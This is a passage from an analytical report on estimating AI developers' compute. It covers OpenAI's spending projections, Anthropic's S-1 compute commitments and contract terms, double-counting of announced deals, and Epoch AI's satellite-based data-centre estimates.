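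Other forecasts from that month allow a rough estimate of OpenAI's total spending, including salaries and all other costs. The Decoder lists the company's expected cash burn, and The Decoder's *OpenAI has reportedly misjudged its cash burn by $80 billion* lists its expected revenue. Total spending is the sum of the two. The last two columns are illustrative calculations and ignore differences between revenue and cash received.

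| Year | Revenue ($bn) | Cash burn ($bn) | Total spending ($bn) | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 13 | 9 | 22 | |
| 2026 | 30 | 17 | 47 | 2.1 |
| 2027 | 60 | 35 | 95 | 2.0 |
| 2028 | 100 | 47 | 147 | 1.5 |
| 2029 | 145 | 8 | 153 | 1.0 |
| 2030 | 200 | −38 | 162 | 1.1 |

OpenAI's projected spending doubles twice and then almost stops growing. The total is $626 billion. The Decoder's *OpenAI plans $100 billion in extra spending on reserve servers* gives a figure of $450 billion for servers, which would be 72% of the total, so compute must follow roughly the same curve. The amounts were soon out of date because OpenAI drew them up before signing its latest computing deals (Fortune, 2025).

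The early-2026 documents show a milder version of this pattern. OpenAI planned to spend $32 billion on training in 2026, about $65 billion in 2027, and a total of nearly $440 billion through 2030. If that total starts in 2026, about $343 billion remains for 2028 through 2030, so spending would need to grow only 1.3x a year after doubling in 2027.

### Rent and capital spending

An owner pays most of the cost of its fleet up front, so its capital spending each year depends on how much capacity it adds, while a renter's yearly bill depends on the average size of its fleet. Suppose a fleet starts at 2 GW and grows steadily by 2 GW a year for three years. At $38 billion per GW, an owner spends $76 billion each year. At a rent of $13 billion per GW per year, a renter with the same fleet pays $39 billion, then $65 billion, then $91 billion.

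If building then stops, the owner's capital spending drops to the cost of replacements, while the renter keeps paying $104 billion a year. So a forecaster can't apply the growth rate of Google's or Meta's capital spending to OpenAI's bill.

OpenAI's totals may also start to mix the two kinds of spending. In July 2026 the company announced an initial $20 billion investment in Project Camellia, a Georgia data centre that, according to the Journal, is the first site where OpenAI is the lead designer and developer.

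### Spreading a total over the years

OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on compute in 2025. Its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion in 2026, which Epoch AI cites as evidence that its fleet is still growing fast. That is a growth factor of 3.1 for 2026. If spending then grows by a constant factor *g* until 2030,

Total for 2026–2030 = $50 billion × (1 + *g* + *g*² + *g*³ + *g*⁴).

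Solving for *g* gives the results below. They are illustrative arithmetic, not forecasts by OpenAI.

| Total for 2026–2030 | Annual growth factor after 2026 | Spending in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| $600 billion | 1.45 | $220 billion |
| $750 billion | 1.57 | $304 billion |
| $856 billion | 1.65 | $366 billion |

All three totals imply a sharp slowdown after 2026. The start year hardly matters because early spending is small. If the $600 billion includes 2025, the growth factor falls only to 1.43. The end year matters far more, since the growth factors would be 1.81, 2.0 and 2.12 if the totals stopped at the end of 2029. Reuters and the Journal both wrote "through 2030", so a 2029 end is unlikely.

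The 2026 figure may be too low. The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) reports that spending accelerated sharply in the second half of the year. With revenue of $35 billion, a burn of $45 billion means total spending of about $80 billion. Compute makes up 77% of all spending in the July presentation, and at that share, 2026 compute spending would be about $61 billion. Compute spending would then have to grow 1.53x a year, instead of 1.65x, to total $856 billion.

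Spending could also reach a given total without growing at a constant rate. Each path below adds up to $856 billion (yearly amounts in billions of dollars).

| Path | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front-loaded, with equal yearly increases | 50 | 111 | 171 | 232 | 292 |
| Constant growth | 50 | 82 | 135 | 223 | 366 |
| Back-loaded | 50 | 65 | 105 | 196 | 440 |

Spending in 2027 is 70% higher on the front-loaded path than on the back-loaded one, a large difference for forecasting the models of 2028. The total is consistent with both paths, but OpenAI's revenue forecast fits the front-loaded one better. OpenAI expects revenue of $350 billion in 2030. Its compute spending that year would exceed this revenue with constant growth, and would exceed it by $90 billion on the back-loaded path. Yet in early 2026, OpenAI still expected a positive cash flow of $39 billion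 in 2030. The front-loaded path leaves $58 billion for all other costs, which is close to their five-year average, so OpenAI would roughly break even.

The newest forecast for 2027 also supports the front-loaded path. *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026) reports that OpenAI expects revenue of about $105 billion and a cash burn of $40 billion that year. If 77% of the combined $145 billion goes to compute, OpenAI would spend about $111 billion on it. This estimate is rough because the compute share may change from year to year, but it is well above the $82 billion implied by constant growth. Together with the yearly plans from 2025 and early 2026, it makes a front-loaded path the better default.

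Lists of contracts are a poor substitute for yearly figures. Tunguz assumed that most of OpenAI's deals would start slowly, and projected that spending would rise steeply from $14 billion in 2026 to $295 billion in 2030. He gives a margin of error of 30–50%, but his 2026 figure is less than a third of Brockman's. Mark Moerdler, an analyst at Bernstein, used several of the same deals and got a much flatter curve. *伯恩斯坦*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026), reports his estimate of $614 billion through 2030, with yearly spending peaking at $184 billion in 2031. His curve is flatter partly because he counts only disclosed agreements, and OpenAI will presumably sign more.

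### From dollars to compute

Spending growth understates compute growth as long as chips improve. The basic conversion is

Compute growth factor = spending growth factor × yearly gain in compute per dollar.

Epoch AI estimates that AI chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year. Multiplying the 2026 spending factor of 3.1 by 1.3 gives 4.1, close to the fourfold growth in H100e that Epoch AI expects. After 2026, the three totals imply that the average fleet grows by about 1.9x, 2.0x and 2.1x a year.

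The assumed yearly gain in compute per dollar affects the projection as much as the choice of spending total. With a 30% gain, $600 billion pays for an average fleet in 2030 about 13 times as large as in 2026, and $856 billion pays for one 21 times as large. With a 15% gain, $856 billion pays for a fleet only about 13 times as large. Whitfill and colleagues assume that compute per dollar keeps improving at its 2018–2025 rate, and they acknowledge that the conversion involves guesswork about chips, utilisation and prices.

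OpenAI also pays rents rather than chip prices, and rents depend on supply and demand. Epoch AI reports that the price of a GPU-hour rose about 30% in 2026 as compute ran short. After a 30% rise, a fixed budget buys 23% less compute. By December, The Information was reporting unsold Nvidia servers and falling rental rates, so the 2026 price rise may not last.

Long contracts delay the effect of price changes. Moerdler says OpenAI's large agreements usually last five to eight years. Until a contract ends or is renegotiated, OpenAI pays the agreed price even if market prices rise or fall. Better chips likewise improve only the newly rented part of the fleet. While spending triples each year, most of it goes to recent hardware. Once growth slows, older contracts make up a larger share of spending and the average gain per dollar shrinks. A 15% gain is therefore a reasonable low case for the end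 of the decade.

Developers that prepay for compute spend the money years before they get the compute. OpenAI has paid Georgia Power what one of its executives called a "meaningful amount" to reserve 3.2 GW for Project Camellia, and the utility will deliver that power between 2028 and 2032. If OpenAI counts the payment as compute spending in 2026, a forecaster who divides that year's spending by a rental price will overestimate how many chips OpenAI has.

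### Do the dollars match the gigawatts?

The capacity milestones imply growth of about 2.5x a year until the end of 2027 and 1.36x afterwards, while the spending totals imply a steady 1.45x to 1.65x after 2026. Most of this gap comes from comparing year-end capacity with full-year spending. On the smooth path through OpenAI's milestones, average capacity grows from about 4 GW in 2026 to 27 GW in 2030, or 1.6x a year. This is in line with the $750 billion and $856 billion totals if the rent per gigawatt stays constant.

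Comparing levels is more revealing. Brockman's $50 billion for an average of 4 GW comes to $12.5 billion per GW-year, a little less than the roughly $14 billion that OpenAI paid in 2025. The smooth path adds up to about 75 GW-years from 2026 to 2030, which would cost $940 billion at $12.5 billion each. The $856 billion total is 9% lower, a small difference for such a rough calculation.

The $600 billion total seems too low for OpenAI's 30 GW target. It allows $8 billion per GW per year, while an owner needs $7.6 billion a year just to recover $38 billion per GW over five years, before paying for electricity, interest or staff. The two figures could be consistent if much of the capacity arrived very late, or if the 30 GW is facility power and the IT power is lower. OpenAI gave investors the 30 GW target in April, so February's total may also have assumed a smaller fleet. The later increases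 in projected spending may partly reflect the cost of reaching the target.

For these reasons, $856 billion is the better total to use alongside the gigawatt milestones. However, OpenAI supplied both, so their agreement shows that its plans are consistent with each other but not that it will carry them out.

### Projections made while raising money

OpenAI made most of these projections while it was trying to raise money. In February 2026 it was seeking more than $100 billion from investors and preparing to go public. That gave it reasons to project high revenue and a believable date for becoming profitable. Its incentives on compute were mixed, because a large total suggests ambition but could raise doubts about whether the company can pay its bills.

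OpenAI's revisions suggest that its cash burn forecasts and its 2030 cash flow forecast deserve the most suspicion. In early 2025 OpenAI expected to burn $8 billion in 2026. It raised that to $17 billion in September 2025, to $25 billion in early 2026 and to $45 billion by December. Its revenue forecast for 2026 was much more accurate, rising only from $30 billion to about $35 billion. Over the first three of these forecasts, expected burn for 2028 rose from $11 billion to $85 billion, yet the forecast for 2030 stayed at a positive cash flow of $38 billion to $41 billion, which makes the 2030 figure look more like a target than a calculation.

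Compute totals have mostly risen too. Siegler quotes a 2024 report by The Information that OpenAI expected to spend over $200 billion by the end of the decade, with 60–80% going to training and running models. That is at least $120 billion for compute, about a seventh of the latest total. A forecaster might have cut the early projections out of distrust, because OpenAI was raising money, but they were already lower than its later plans. OpenAI may still not spend what it now plans, and so far only the figures for 2025 and 2026 can be compared with what happened.

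People who defend these projections against the charge of bias often argue that lenders and suppliers have their own money at stake and check the numbers. If OpenAI prepared the July presentation for a computing deal, it is a good example, since a supplier has to judge whether its customer could keep paying for years. Lenders are also cautious. OpenAI has no credit rating from the major agencies, which makes borrowing expensive, and by December 2026 it was struggling to close a funding round that it had already reduced to $20 billion.

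While compute is scarce, however, large cloud providers have less reason to question OpenAI's forecast for 2030, because they can presumably rent the same chips to someone else. Moerdler sees little near-term contract risk for these providers, according to EconoTimes' *Analyst Sees Limited Near-Term Contract Risk for OpenAI's Cloud Providers* (2026). Moerdler considers specialised compute companies more exposed if the shortage eases, because they rely on expensive financing.

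Investors can also misread the figures they check. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that an estimate of about $70 billion for OpenAI's annualised revenue circulated in September 2026, when OpenAI's own figure was close to $50 billion. Investors had raised OpenAI's figure to match Anthropic's accounting, which counts sales through cloud partners. When the lower number came out in October, CoreWeave's shares fell 8% and Oracle's 6%.

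OpenAI plans to pay for about three quarters of its spending through 2030 out of revenue. If revenue came in 20% below plan, the company would have to raise another $168 billion or spend less, and compute is by far its largest cost. For comparison, it raised $122 billion in March 2026. Friar has told colleagues that she worries about paying for future computing contracts if revenue grows too slowly. OpenAI's projected spending, including on compute in 2029 and 2030, therefore depends on revenue it has yet to earn.

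## Contracts and securities filings

A contract covers compute that a developer has already agreed to buy, while a projection for investors also includes compute it hopes to afford. Companies that offer shares to the public in the United States must disclose their important contracts in Form S-1, a registration statement they file with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Investors can sue over false statements in an S-1, so it is better evidence than a memo or a leaked presentation.

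Anthropic submitted a draft S-1 confidentially on 1 June 2026, published the document on 26 October and amended it on 2 and 10 November. Its shares began trading on 19 November (The Paypers, *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*, 2026). The sections of the S-1 useful to forecasters cover Anthropic's past spending on compute and the payments it has agreed to make in later years.

### What Anthropic has already spent

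Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on compute in 2025, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei’s $518 Billion Bet Gives AI’s Infrastructure Leaders the Upper Hand* (2026). That is slightly more than the $6.8 billion of cloud spending in earlier reports, perhaps because it includes other infrastructure. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) reports spending of $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026, and Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026) gives $5.6 billion for the second quarter. CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026) puts the first nine months at $18.8 billion. That was $14.4 billion more than in the same months of 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). Subtracting these totals from one another gives approximate quarterly spending.

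| Quarter | Compute expense | Growth on the previous quarter |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2025 | $2.1 billion | |
| October–December 2025 | $2.9 billion | 1.4x |
| January–March 2026 | $3.3 billion | 1.1x |
| April–June 2026 | $5.6 billion | 1.7x |
| July–September 2026 | $9.9 billion | 1.8x |

Anthropic's fleet probably grew more slowly than 1.8x in the latest quarter, because the company paid higher prices for some of its compute. The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026) reports that Anthropic secured $5 billion of capacity through short-term commitments, which cost significantly more than multi-year agreements. If all of that fell into the quarter's $9.9 billion expense, the multi-year agreements cost about $4.9 billion. Converting the full $9.9 billion into chips at long-term rents would therefore overestimate the fleet.

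### Most of the compute goes to research

At most 27% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to serving paying customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). At least 66% went to training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude, and up to 7% to free access. A year earlier, at most 44% went to serving paying customers and at least 52% to training, research and internal use. OpenAI used about half its compute for research in 2025.

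These shares are limits Tom's Hardware calculated from the accounts. Anthropic manages its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and doesn't disclose how it divides the cost. The research share also includes inference, because Anthropic's staff use Claude for their own work. Claude wrote more than 90% of contributions to the company's codebase in September, so this internal inference may be large.

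The press article *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) gives $9.7 billion as Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs for research and development in the first half of 2026. That figure is too high to be research compute, because it exceeds Anthropic's entire compute bill for the period. It may be the total research and development expense, which would include salaries.

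### Bought 12 to 18 months ahead

Anthropic books most of its capacity 12 to 18 months in advance, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026). It therefore booked most of the long-term capacity it used in mid-2026 during the first half of 2025, when its revenue was $1.2 billion. Revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times as high. Anthropic turned to short-term compute because demand had exceeded the capacity it had planned.

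Given this lead time, contracts signed by November 2026 should cover most of the long-term capacity that Anthropic will have at the end of 2027. They probably cover much less of what it will use in 2029 or 2030, since Anthropic will normally sign for that capacity in 2027 or later.

A developer can add compute faster by renting chips that someone else has already installed. Anthropic signed its first agreements with SpaceX in May 2026, and capacity began to arrive the same month. Such a deal moves existing compute from one developer to another without adding to the world's supply.

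The S-1 is much less helpful on physical capacity. Anthropic lists the types of chips it rents but not how much of its compute each type provides or the total in gigawatts. Peterson (2026), an analyst at the investment research firm 22V Research, added up Anthropic's announced deals and concluded that the company was heading from 2 GW at the start of 2026 to over 30 GW by the end of the decade.

### What falls due, and when

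EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports the schedule from the 10 November amendment. Substantially all of the obligations relate to compute and infrastructure. The yearly averages below are simple arithmetic, not figures from Anthropic.

| Period | Amount due | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7 billion | $70.7 billion |
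| October 2027 to December 2030 | $380.9 billion | $117 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | $449.3 billion | $30 billion |
| Total | $900.9 billion | |

Half the total falls after 2030, so that half is of little use for projecting frontier AI in this decade. Equipment leases typically run for five years, and the longest of the big cloud contracts, with Amazon, ends in 2036, so payments in the 2040s are probably for buildings and power.

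The $70.7 billion due in the first year is about 3.2 times Anthropic's annualised compute expense for the second quarter of 2026 ($5.6 billion × 4), but only 1.8 times the annualised expense for the third quarter, because spending rose steeply between the two. Neither multiple is an annual growth factor. The total for the previous twelve months is a better base. Anthropic's compute expense from October 2025 to September 2026 was about $21.8 billion, so the payments due in the following year are 3.25 times as large.

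Even this comparison is approximate, because Anthropic records an expense as compute becomes available to it, while the schedule lists payments by due date. The amounts differ if Anthropic prepays, or if accounting rules spread a lease's cost differently from its rent.

Contracted payments flatten out for any company that signs contracts one or two years ahead, however fast it intends to grow. The sharp slowdown that the schedule seems to show after September 2027 is therefore not evidence that Anthropic plans one. The average of $117 billion is 1.7 times $70.7 billion, but the midpoints of the two periods are more than two years apart, so the implied growth is only about 1.3x a year.

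### Why reports give such different totals

Between September and November 2026, press figures for Anthropic's commitments ranged from $450 billion to $900 billion. The figures differ mostly because reporters used documents from different dates and added up different contracts.

| Total | Reported | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| $518 billion | 29 September | six suppliers named in a confidential draft |
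| $542–567 billion | 26 October | $417 billion of contracts, plus Google chips for 2028–2031 |
| $782–807 billion | 26 October | every deal with a stated amount in the public S-1 |
| $895.4 billion | 2 November | Anthropic's own total |
| $900.9 billion | 10 November | Anthropic's own total, updated |

The $518 billion comes from a Reuters report that CNA carried as *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* (2026). It is the sum of $161.2 billion for Broadcom, $111.1 billion for Google, $110 billion for Amazon, up to $84.5 billion for SpaceX's AI unit, $31.4 billion for Microsoft and about $20 billion for AMD. Reuters also wrote that about 80% of the total was non-cancellable or had to be paid regardless of usage. The Broadcom, Google, Amazon and Microsoft contracts add up to about that share.

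Forlini added $417 billion of contracts to the $125–150 billion that Anthropic expects to pay for Google's chips between 2028 and 2031. She writes that Anthropic signed the $417 billion in contracts on 31 December 2025, but that date must be wrong, because Anthropic's purchase commitments were then about $55 billion.

Several outlets report the estimate of up to $807 billion, including the New York Times in Muppidi and Hirsch's article on the S-1, *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business*. Tom's Hardware reaches it by adding up nine arrangements. Some of the amounts are minimums ("at least $110.0 billion" for Amazon), others are maximums ("up to $120.5 billion" for SpaceX), and some are estimates, so their sum is neither a minimum nor a maximum. Other reports counted only cloud contracts. Kahn's article put these at $475 billion, and a Wall Street Journal article that Zvi quotes in *Anthropic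 Files Its S-1* put them at about $450 billion.

Anthropic left its own total blank in October and filled it in a week later. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026) explains that two numbers then appeared, $320.0 billion in the table of contractual obligations and $895.4 billion in aggregate. The aggregate also includes contracts that Anthropic signed after 30 September, and presumably leases on equipment it had not yet received. Neither number includes another $150–175 billion for the later Google chips and the AMD deal, because those arrangements have no fixed dollar commitment.

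Without those two arrangements, the $807 billion tally falls to $637 billion. If the aggregate includes the other deals at their stated values, about $258 billion of it comes from agreements missing from the tally. Some of that may be for Anthropic Direct, the company's programme to lease computing equipment in data centres that partners run for it. Forlini reports $125.2 billion in rent under the programme's five-year leases. But the Broadcom leases also run for five years, so the two amounts may partly cover the same equipment.

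The best total for projecting compute is $900.9 billion, because it is the latest and comes with due dates. The arrangements without fixed amounts are less certain and belong on a separate line.

### Which payments Anthropic can avoid

Under a take-or-pay contract, the customer pays for a minimum amount even if it uses less. Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b* describes Anthropic's contract with Amazon, which has such a term. If Anthropic has spent less than $110 billion by April 2036, it has to pay Amazon the difference. Anthropic can cancel only if Amazon commits a material breach.

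The table shows the five largest deals with definite terms, using the amounts in the October S-1. Each yearly average is the deal's amount divided by the contract's length in years, except for SpaceX, where the average is based on the monthly fee at full delivery.

| Supplier | Amount | Average per year | Can Anthropic leave early? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | $161.2 billion | $32 billion | only after a default |
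| SpaceX | up to $120.5 billion | $37 billion | yes, from early 2027, with 90 days' notice |
| Google | at least $114.5 billion | $16 billion | only after a breach by Google |
| Amazon | at least $110 billion | $11 billion | only after a breach by Amazon |
| Microsoft | at least $44.9 billion | $7 billion | after a breach, or for capacity not delivered |

Anthropic's SpaceX deal has the largest yearly amount and the weakest commitment. Its initial periods end in January and March 2027. If Anthropic gave notice on everything at the end of March, it would stop paying at the end of June and save about $9 billion by September and roughly $71 billion by May 2029. It is unclear whether the $900.9 billion counts the SpaceX deal at full value. If it does, cancelling would cut the yearly average for October 2027 to December 2030 from $117 billion to about $98 billion.

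SpaceX can also end the deal with 90 days' notice. It might take the chips back to train its own models, which would leave Anthropic short of compute even if Anthropic could pay.

Two smaller contracts depend on whether the supplier delivers. The cloud company Nscale can bill Anthropic up to $44.6 billion, but only for capacity it has delivered and Anthropic has accepted. Lambda's contract is worth about $41.3 billion, but either side can end $34.9 billion of it if Lambda doesn't secure the lease on a building in time.

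A firm payment doesn't guarantee a fixed amount of compute. Anthropic's contract with Amazon sets a minimum in dollars, so Anthropic should get more compute for the same money if Amazon's newer chips are cheaper to use. A five-year lease on particular chips doesn't offer this benefit.

### Neither a forecast nor a minimum

Some investors treat a schedule of firm commitments as the least a company will spend. Anthropic's recent history gives this view some support, because its purchase commitments rose from $55 billion at the end of 2025 to $265.6 billion in June and $313.8 billion in September. In the eight days between the November amendments, the total rose by another $5.5 billion, of which $4.1 billion falls before the end of 2030.

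Short-term purchases add to the amounts in the schedule. They may have made up half of Anthropic's compute expense in the third quarter, and the company expects to use more short-term compute in the near future. If it spent $5 billion a quarter on short-term compute over the following year, and none of that were in the schedule, its compute bill would be about $91 billion instead of $70.7 billion.

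The schedule also looks small beside Anthropic's announced deals. OpenAI pays about $12.5 billion per gigawatt-year of compute. At that price, the $451.6 billion due before the end of 2030 would buy about 36 gigawatt-years. A steady rise from 4 GW in autumn 2026 to Peterson's 30 GW would require about 72 gigawatt-years. Anthropic may pay less than OpenAI, but it would probably still have to sign many more contracts to reach 30 GW.

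In December 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave another reason to expect more spending. He said the company plans its commitments around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile, so that it can still pay if demand disappoints. If it still does this, in most scenarios it will be able to afford more compute than it has contracted. However, he said this before Anthropic signed most of the contracts in the schedule, and the company may have become less cautious during the 2026 shortage.

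But the schedule is not a strict minimum, even without the SpaceX deal. Suppliers can deliver late or fail, and Anthropic warns in its filing that its compute could be "curtailed, repriced, or terminated". Customers and suppliers also renegotiate contracts when one of them can't afford the terms.

Anthropic will very likely be able to pay what it owes in the first year. It had $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, nearly twice what falls due by September 2027, and it then raised more by selling shares. Later payments depend on growth, because an average of $117 billion a year is 1.7 times the third quarter's annualised revenue, before salaries or any other cost. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage, and many of its customers can leave with little or no notice.

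Suppliers are also lending Anthropic part of the money. According to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments* (2026), Anthropic can cover up to $42 billion of its lease payments by issuing Broadcom convertible notes, which are debt that can turn into shares. This makes a default less likely in the next few years, but if Anthropic ran into financial trouble, Broadcom would lose both a customer and the money it had lent.

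For 2027, the schedule is a good central estimate of long-term compute spending, and a forecaster should add something for short-term purchases. For 2029 and 2030, it works better as a low case.

### What suppliers' filings add

Suppliers often disclose a contract before their customer does. SpaceX published its S-1 in May 2026, five months before Anthropic published its own, and Willison (2026) quotes the passage on their contract. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with reduced fees in May and June 2026, and either side could end it with 90 days' notice. The contract was therefore worth at most about $45 billion. Anthropic's confidential draft later listed up to $84.5 billion in spending with SpaceX, and its October S-1 listed up to $120.5 billion, because the companies had signed further deals.

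A monthly fee also helps explain the customer's accounts. At $1.25 billion a month, Anthropic would have paid SpaceX $3.75 billion between July and September, or 38% of its compute expense. Either side can end the deal at short notice, so it may account for much of the $5 billion that Anthropic described as short-term.

In *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, Cape Fear Advisors counted 999 SEC filings that named Anthropic between 1 January and 17 July 2026, before Anthropic's own S-1 was public. A forecaster can use such filings to check dates, prices and locations that the developer leaves out.

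Contracted backlog, which companies report as "remaining performance obligations", is harder to use. It is the revenue customers have agreed to pay for services not yet provided. Oracle's backlog is relevant to OpenAI because Oracle is one of its main suppliers of compute. But a single total for all customers gives only an upper limit for OpenAI's share, and it doesn't show how many gigawatts Oracle has promised or when they will come online. Backlog also generally excludes revenue that a customer can cancel without a substantial penalty. Most of the SpaceX deal would therefore not count, although it could become one of Anthropic's largest sources of compute.

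### Counting the same chips twice

A data centre needs chips, a building and money, and a developer may sign a separate agreement for each. A forecaster who adds up all the announcements will then count the same capacity several times.

Adding up a developer's contracts can count the same compute twice, as in an example Epoch AI traced from Anthropic's November 2025 plan to invest $50 billion in American infrastructure. Anthropic leased more than 1 GW of Google's TPU chips and arranged for Fluidstack to provide five data centres. Lenders financed the chips and the buildings separately, with about $35 billion of debt for the chips. If the buildings can also hold 1 GW, adding the two agreements gives 2 GW, although Anthropic gets only 1 GW of compute.

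Anthropic has to pay for both the chips and the buildings, so their costs can be added together. Adding the $35 billion of debt to the rent for the same chips would be double-counting, because the rent repays the debt.

A single batch of chips can produce several accounting entries, as Broadcom's $63 billion financing deal of October 2026 shows. Banks and the investment firm Blackstone are funding a new company that will buy chips and networking equipment from Broadcom and lease them to Anthropic. For the same equipment, Broadcom will record a sale, the new company will record an asset and debt, and Anthropic will record a lease obligation. Broadcom has also guaranteed part of the debt and could be liable for up to about $43 billion.

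Company names can also lead to double counting. Anthropic announced on its website in April 2026 that it had signed an agreement with Google and Broadcom for "multiple gigawatts" of TPU capacity starting in 2027. Google designs TPUs with Broadcom's help, so a list with separate entries for a Google deal and a Broadcom deal may include the same gigawatts twice.

The safest method is to count gigawatts at only one stage, such as chips, and use the other stages as a check. If a developer has ordered chips for 3 GW but has buildings and power for only 2 GW, it can run 2 GW. OpenAI's agreements with chip suppliers and cloud providers may overlap, so its 10 GW partnership with Nvidia should not be added to its cloud contracts without evidence that they cover different sites.

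### OpenAI's confidential filing

OpenAI has confidentially submitted a draft S-1, according to Tom's Hardware, but Altman then said it would not go public in 2026. The Paypers reports that a listing could come as early as 2027. Brockman expects the company to be ready by then.

Outsiders learn almost nothing about a developer's compute from a confidential draft filing. When Anthropic announced its draft in June, it disclosed no compute spending or contracts. Reuters obtained details in late September, and the public version followed in October, but its table of obligations was blank until November. OpenAI's table of obligations could likewise appear only shortly before its shares go on sale.

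When it does, forecasters will be able to compare the $856 billion that OpenAI projects for 2026 to 2030 with the amount it has signed for. They will also see how much of the signed amount OpenAI could cancel, and whether the payments rise as early as its yearly forecasts suggest.

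## Construction observed, and how earlier announcements turned out

A developer can sign a contract years before the first chip runs, so forecasters also track construction. Large data centres are hard to hide, because their cooling equipment stands outdoors and their builders need permits that local governments publish. Epoch AI uses this evidence to maintain a public directory of AI data centres, with estimates of each site's power, compute and cost. In late November 2026 the directory listed 99 sites with 15.7 GW of IT power.

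### From cooling equipment to chips

Epoch AI's researchers find sites through news reports, company announcements and satellite images. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists three features that distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse: outdoor cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. The researchers then search for permits. Diesel generators pollute, so a builder normally needs an air quality permit, which gives the number and power of the generators. Many builders install enough backup to run the whole site. But at the largest AI sites the backup is increasingly too small to do this, so a forecaster who relied on it would underestimate the site's power.

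Cooling equipment often gives a better estimate, because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. Epoch AI fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. The model predicts a unit's capacity from its type, its floor area and the number and diameter of its fans. Then

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead.

The overhead corrects for heat from power supplies and lighting. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the researchers counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each. They calculated 210.5 MW of cooling, almost exactly the capacity stated in a permit.

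Epoch AI then converts power to chips and H100e, much as it does for OpenAI's whole fleet. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* puts the IT power of each building on the Texas campus at 103 MW. At 2,090 watts per GB200, a building can run about 49,000 chips, and its builder, Crusoe, reported 50,000. That comes to about 125,000 H100e. If nobody has disclosed the chips at a site, Epoch AI assumes the owner installed the chips it was buying a quarter earlier.

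In principle, a cooling unit's real capacity can be half or twice what Epoch AI's model predicts. The model's results were between 77% and 118% of other available figures, but the researchers had tuned the model on some of the same data. They estimate that an IT power figure has an 80% chance of being within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, which means between about 0.7 and 1.4 GW for a site listed at 1 GW. Misidentified equipment can cause larger errors. The researchers once applied their cooling tower model to air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin and got an impossible 1.5 GW for one building.

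The few outside checks are encouraging. In *xAI's Colossus 2 First Gigawatt Datacenter*, SemiAnalysis counted 119 chillers at the Memphis site in August 2025 and estimated roughly 200 MW of cooling. Two weeks later, Epoch AI counted 121 chillers and estimated the same cooling capacity. But outsiders can't fully reproduce the estimates because Epoch AI's published method doesn't explain how to interpret the satellite images, as the Federation of American Scientists notes in *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

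### Dating each building

Images rarely show when the chips inside a building start running. On 17 April 2026, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) counted four operating buildings at Abilene. Five days later Oracle, which owns the chips, posted that 200 MW was operational there, enough for only two of them. Epoch AI then changed the start date for the other two to 23 May. On 10 September Oracle told investors that it had delivered six buildings with 618 MW. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*, the directory did not show this until 28 October.

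Oracle gave no completion date for the last two buildings. The researchers noticed that Building 8 looked in March roughly as Building 3 had the previous September. Building 3 had taken another seven months to complete, so they assumed the same interval and estimated that both remaining buildings would be finished on 1 November. The directory's total of 824 MW for Abilene therefore includes 206 MW that neither Oracle nor a satellite image had confirmed.

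For sites at an earlier stage, Epoch AI relies on typical construction times. Its *OpenAI Stargate Milam* reports that earlier projects took a median of 2 to 2.5 years from land clearing to 1 GW, which would put this Texas site's completion around the start of 2028. Epoch AI chose the end of 2028 instead because it considers delays more likely than early completion.

In April, five of Stargate's seven US sites had the same projected completion date, the fourth quarter of 2028. Those five sites account for 8.1 GW of facility power. The shared date looks more like a cautious default than five separate schedules. The sites will open building by building, and the developer Vantage expects to hand over the first building in Shackelford County, Texas, in late 2026. A forecaster who assumes all 8.1 GW will arrive at the end of 2028 will underestimate OpenAI's capacity before then.

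### An example: Stargate New Mexico

County commissioners approved Project Jupiter, a campus in southern New Mexico, about a week before OpenAI and its partners named it a Stargate site, according to the Albuquerque Journal's *Doña Ana County's Project Jupiter joins $500 billion Stargate initiative*. Crews began clearing land in autumn 2025. Cleanview, which tracks the project, found no vertical construction as of April 2026. A satellite image from June showed structural work on the main buildings but no finished roofs.

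Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* nevertheless projects 1,750 MW of IT power and 5.1 million H100e for the fourth quarter of 2028. Epoch AI lists the cooling type as unknown, so it must have estimated the power from something other than cooling. It probably used the planned power plant, since the campus is due to get up to 2.45 GW of fuel cells, and dividing that by Epoch AI's usual peak PUE of 1.4 gives exactly 1.75 GW.

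The compute figure also assumes more efficient chips, with 2.9 million H100e per GW compared with 1.24 million at Abilene. If Oracle installed the same chips as at Abilene, the campus would have about 2.2 million H100e, so more than half of the projected compute depends on further gains in chip efficiency.

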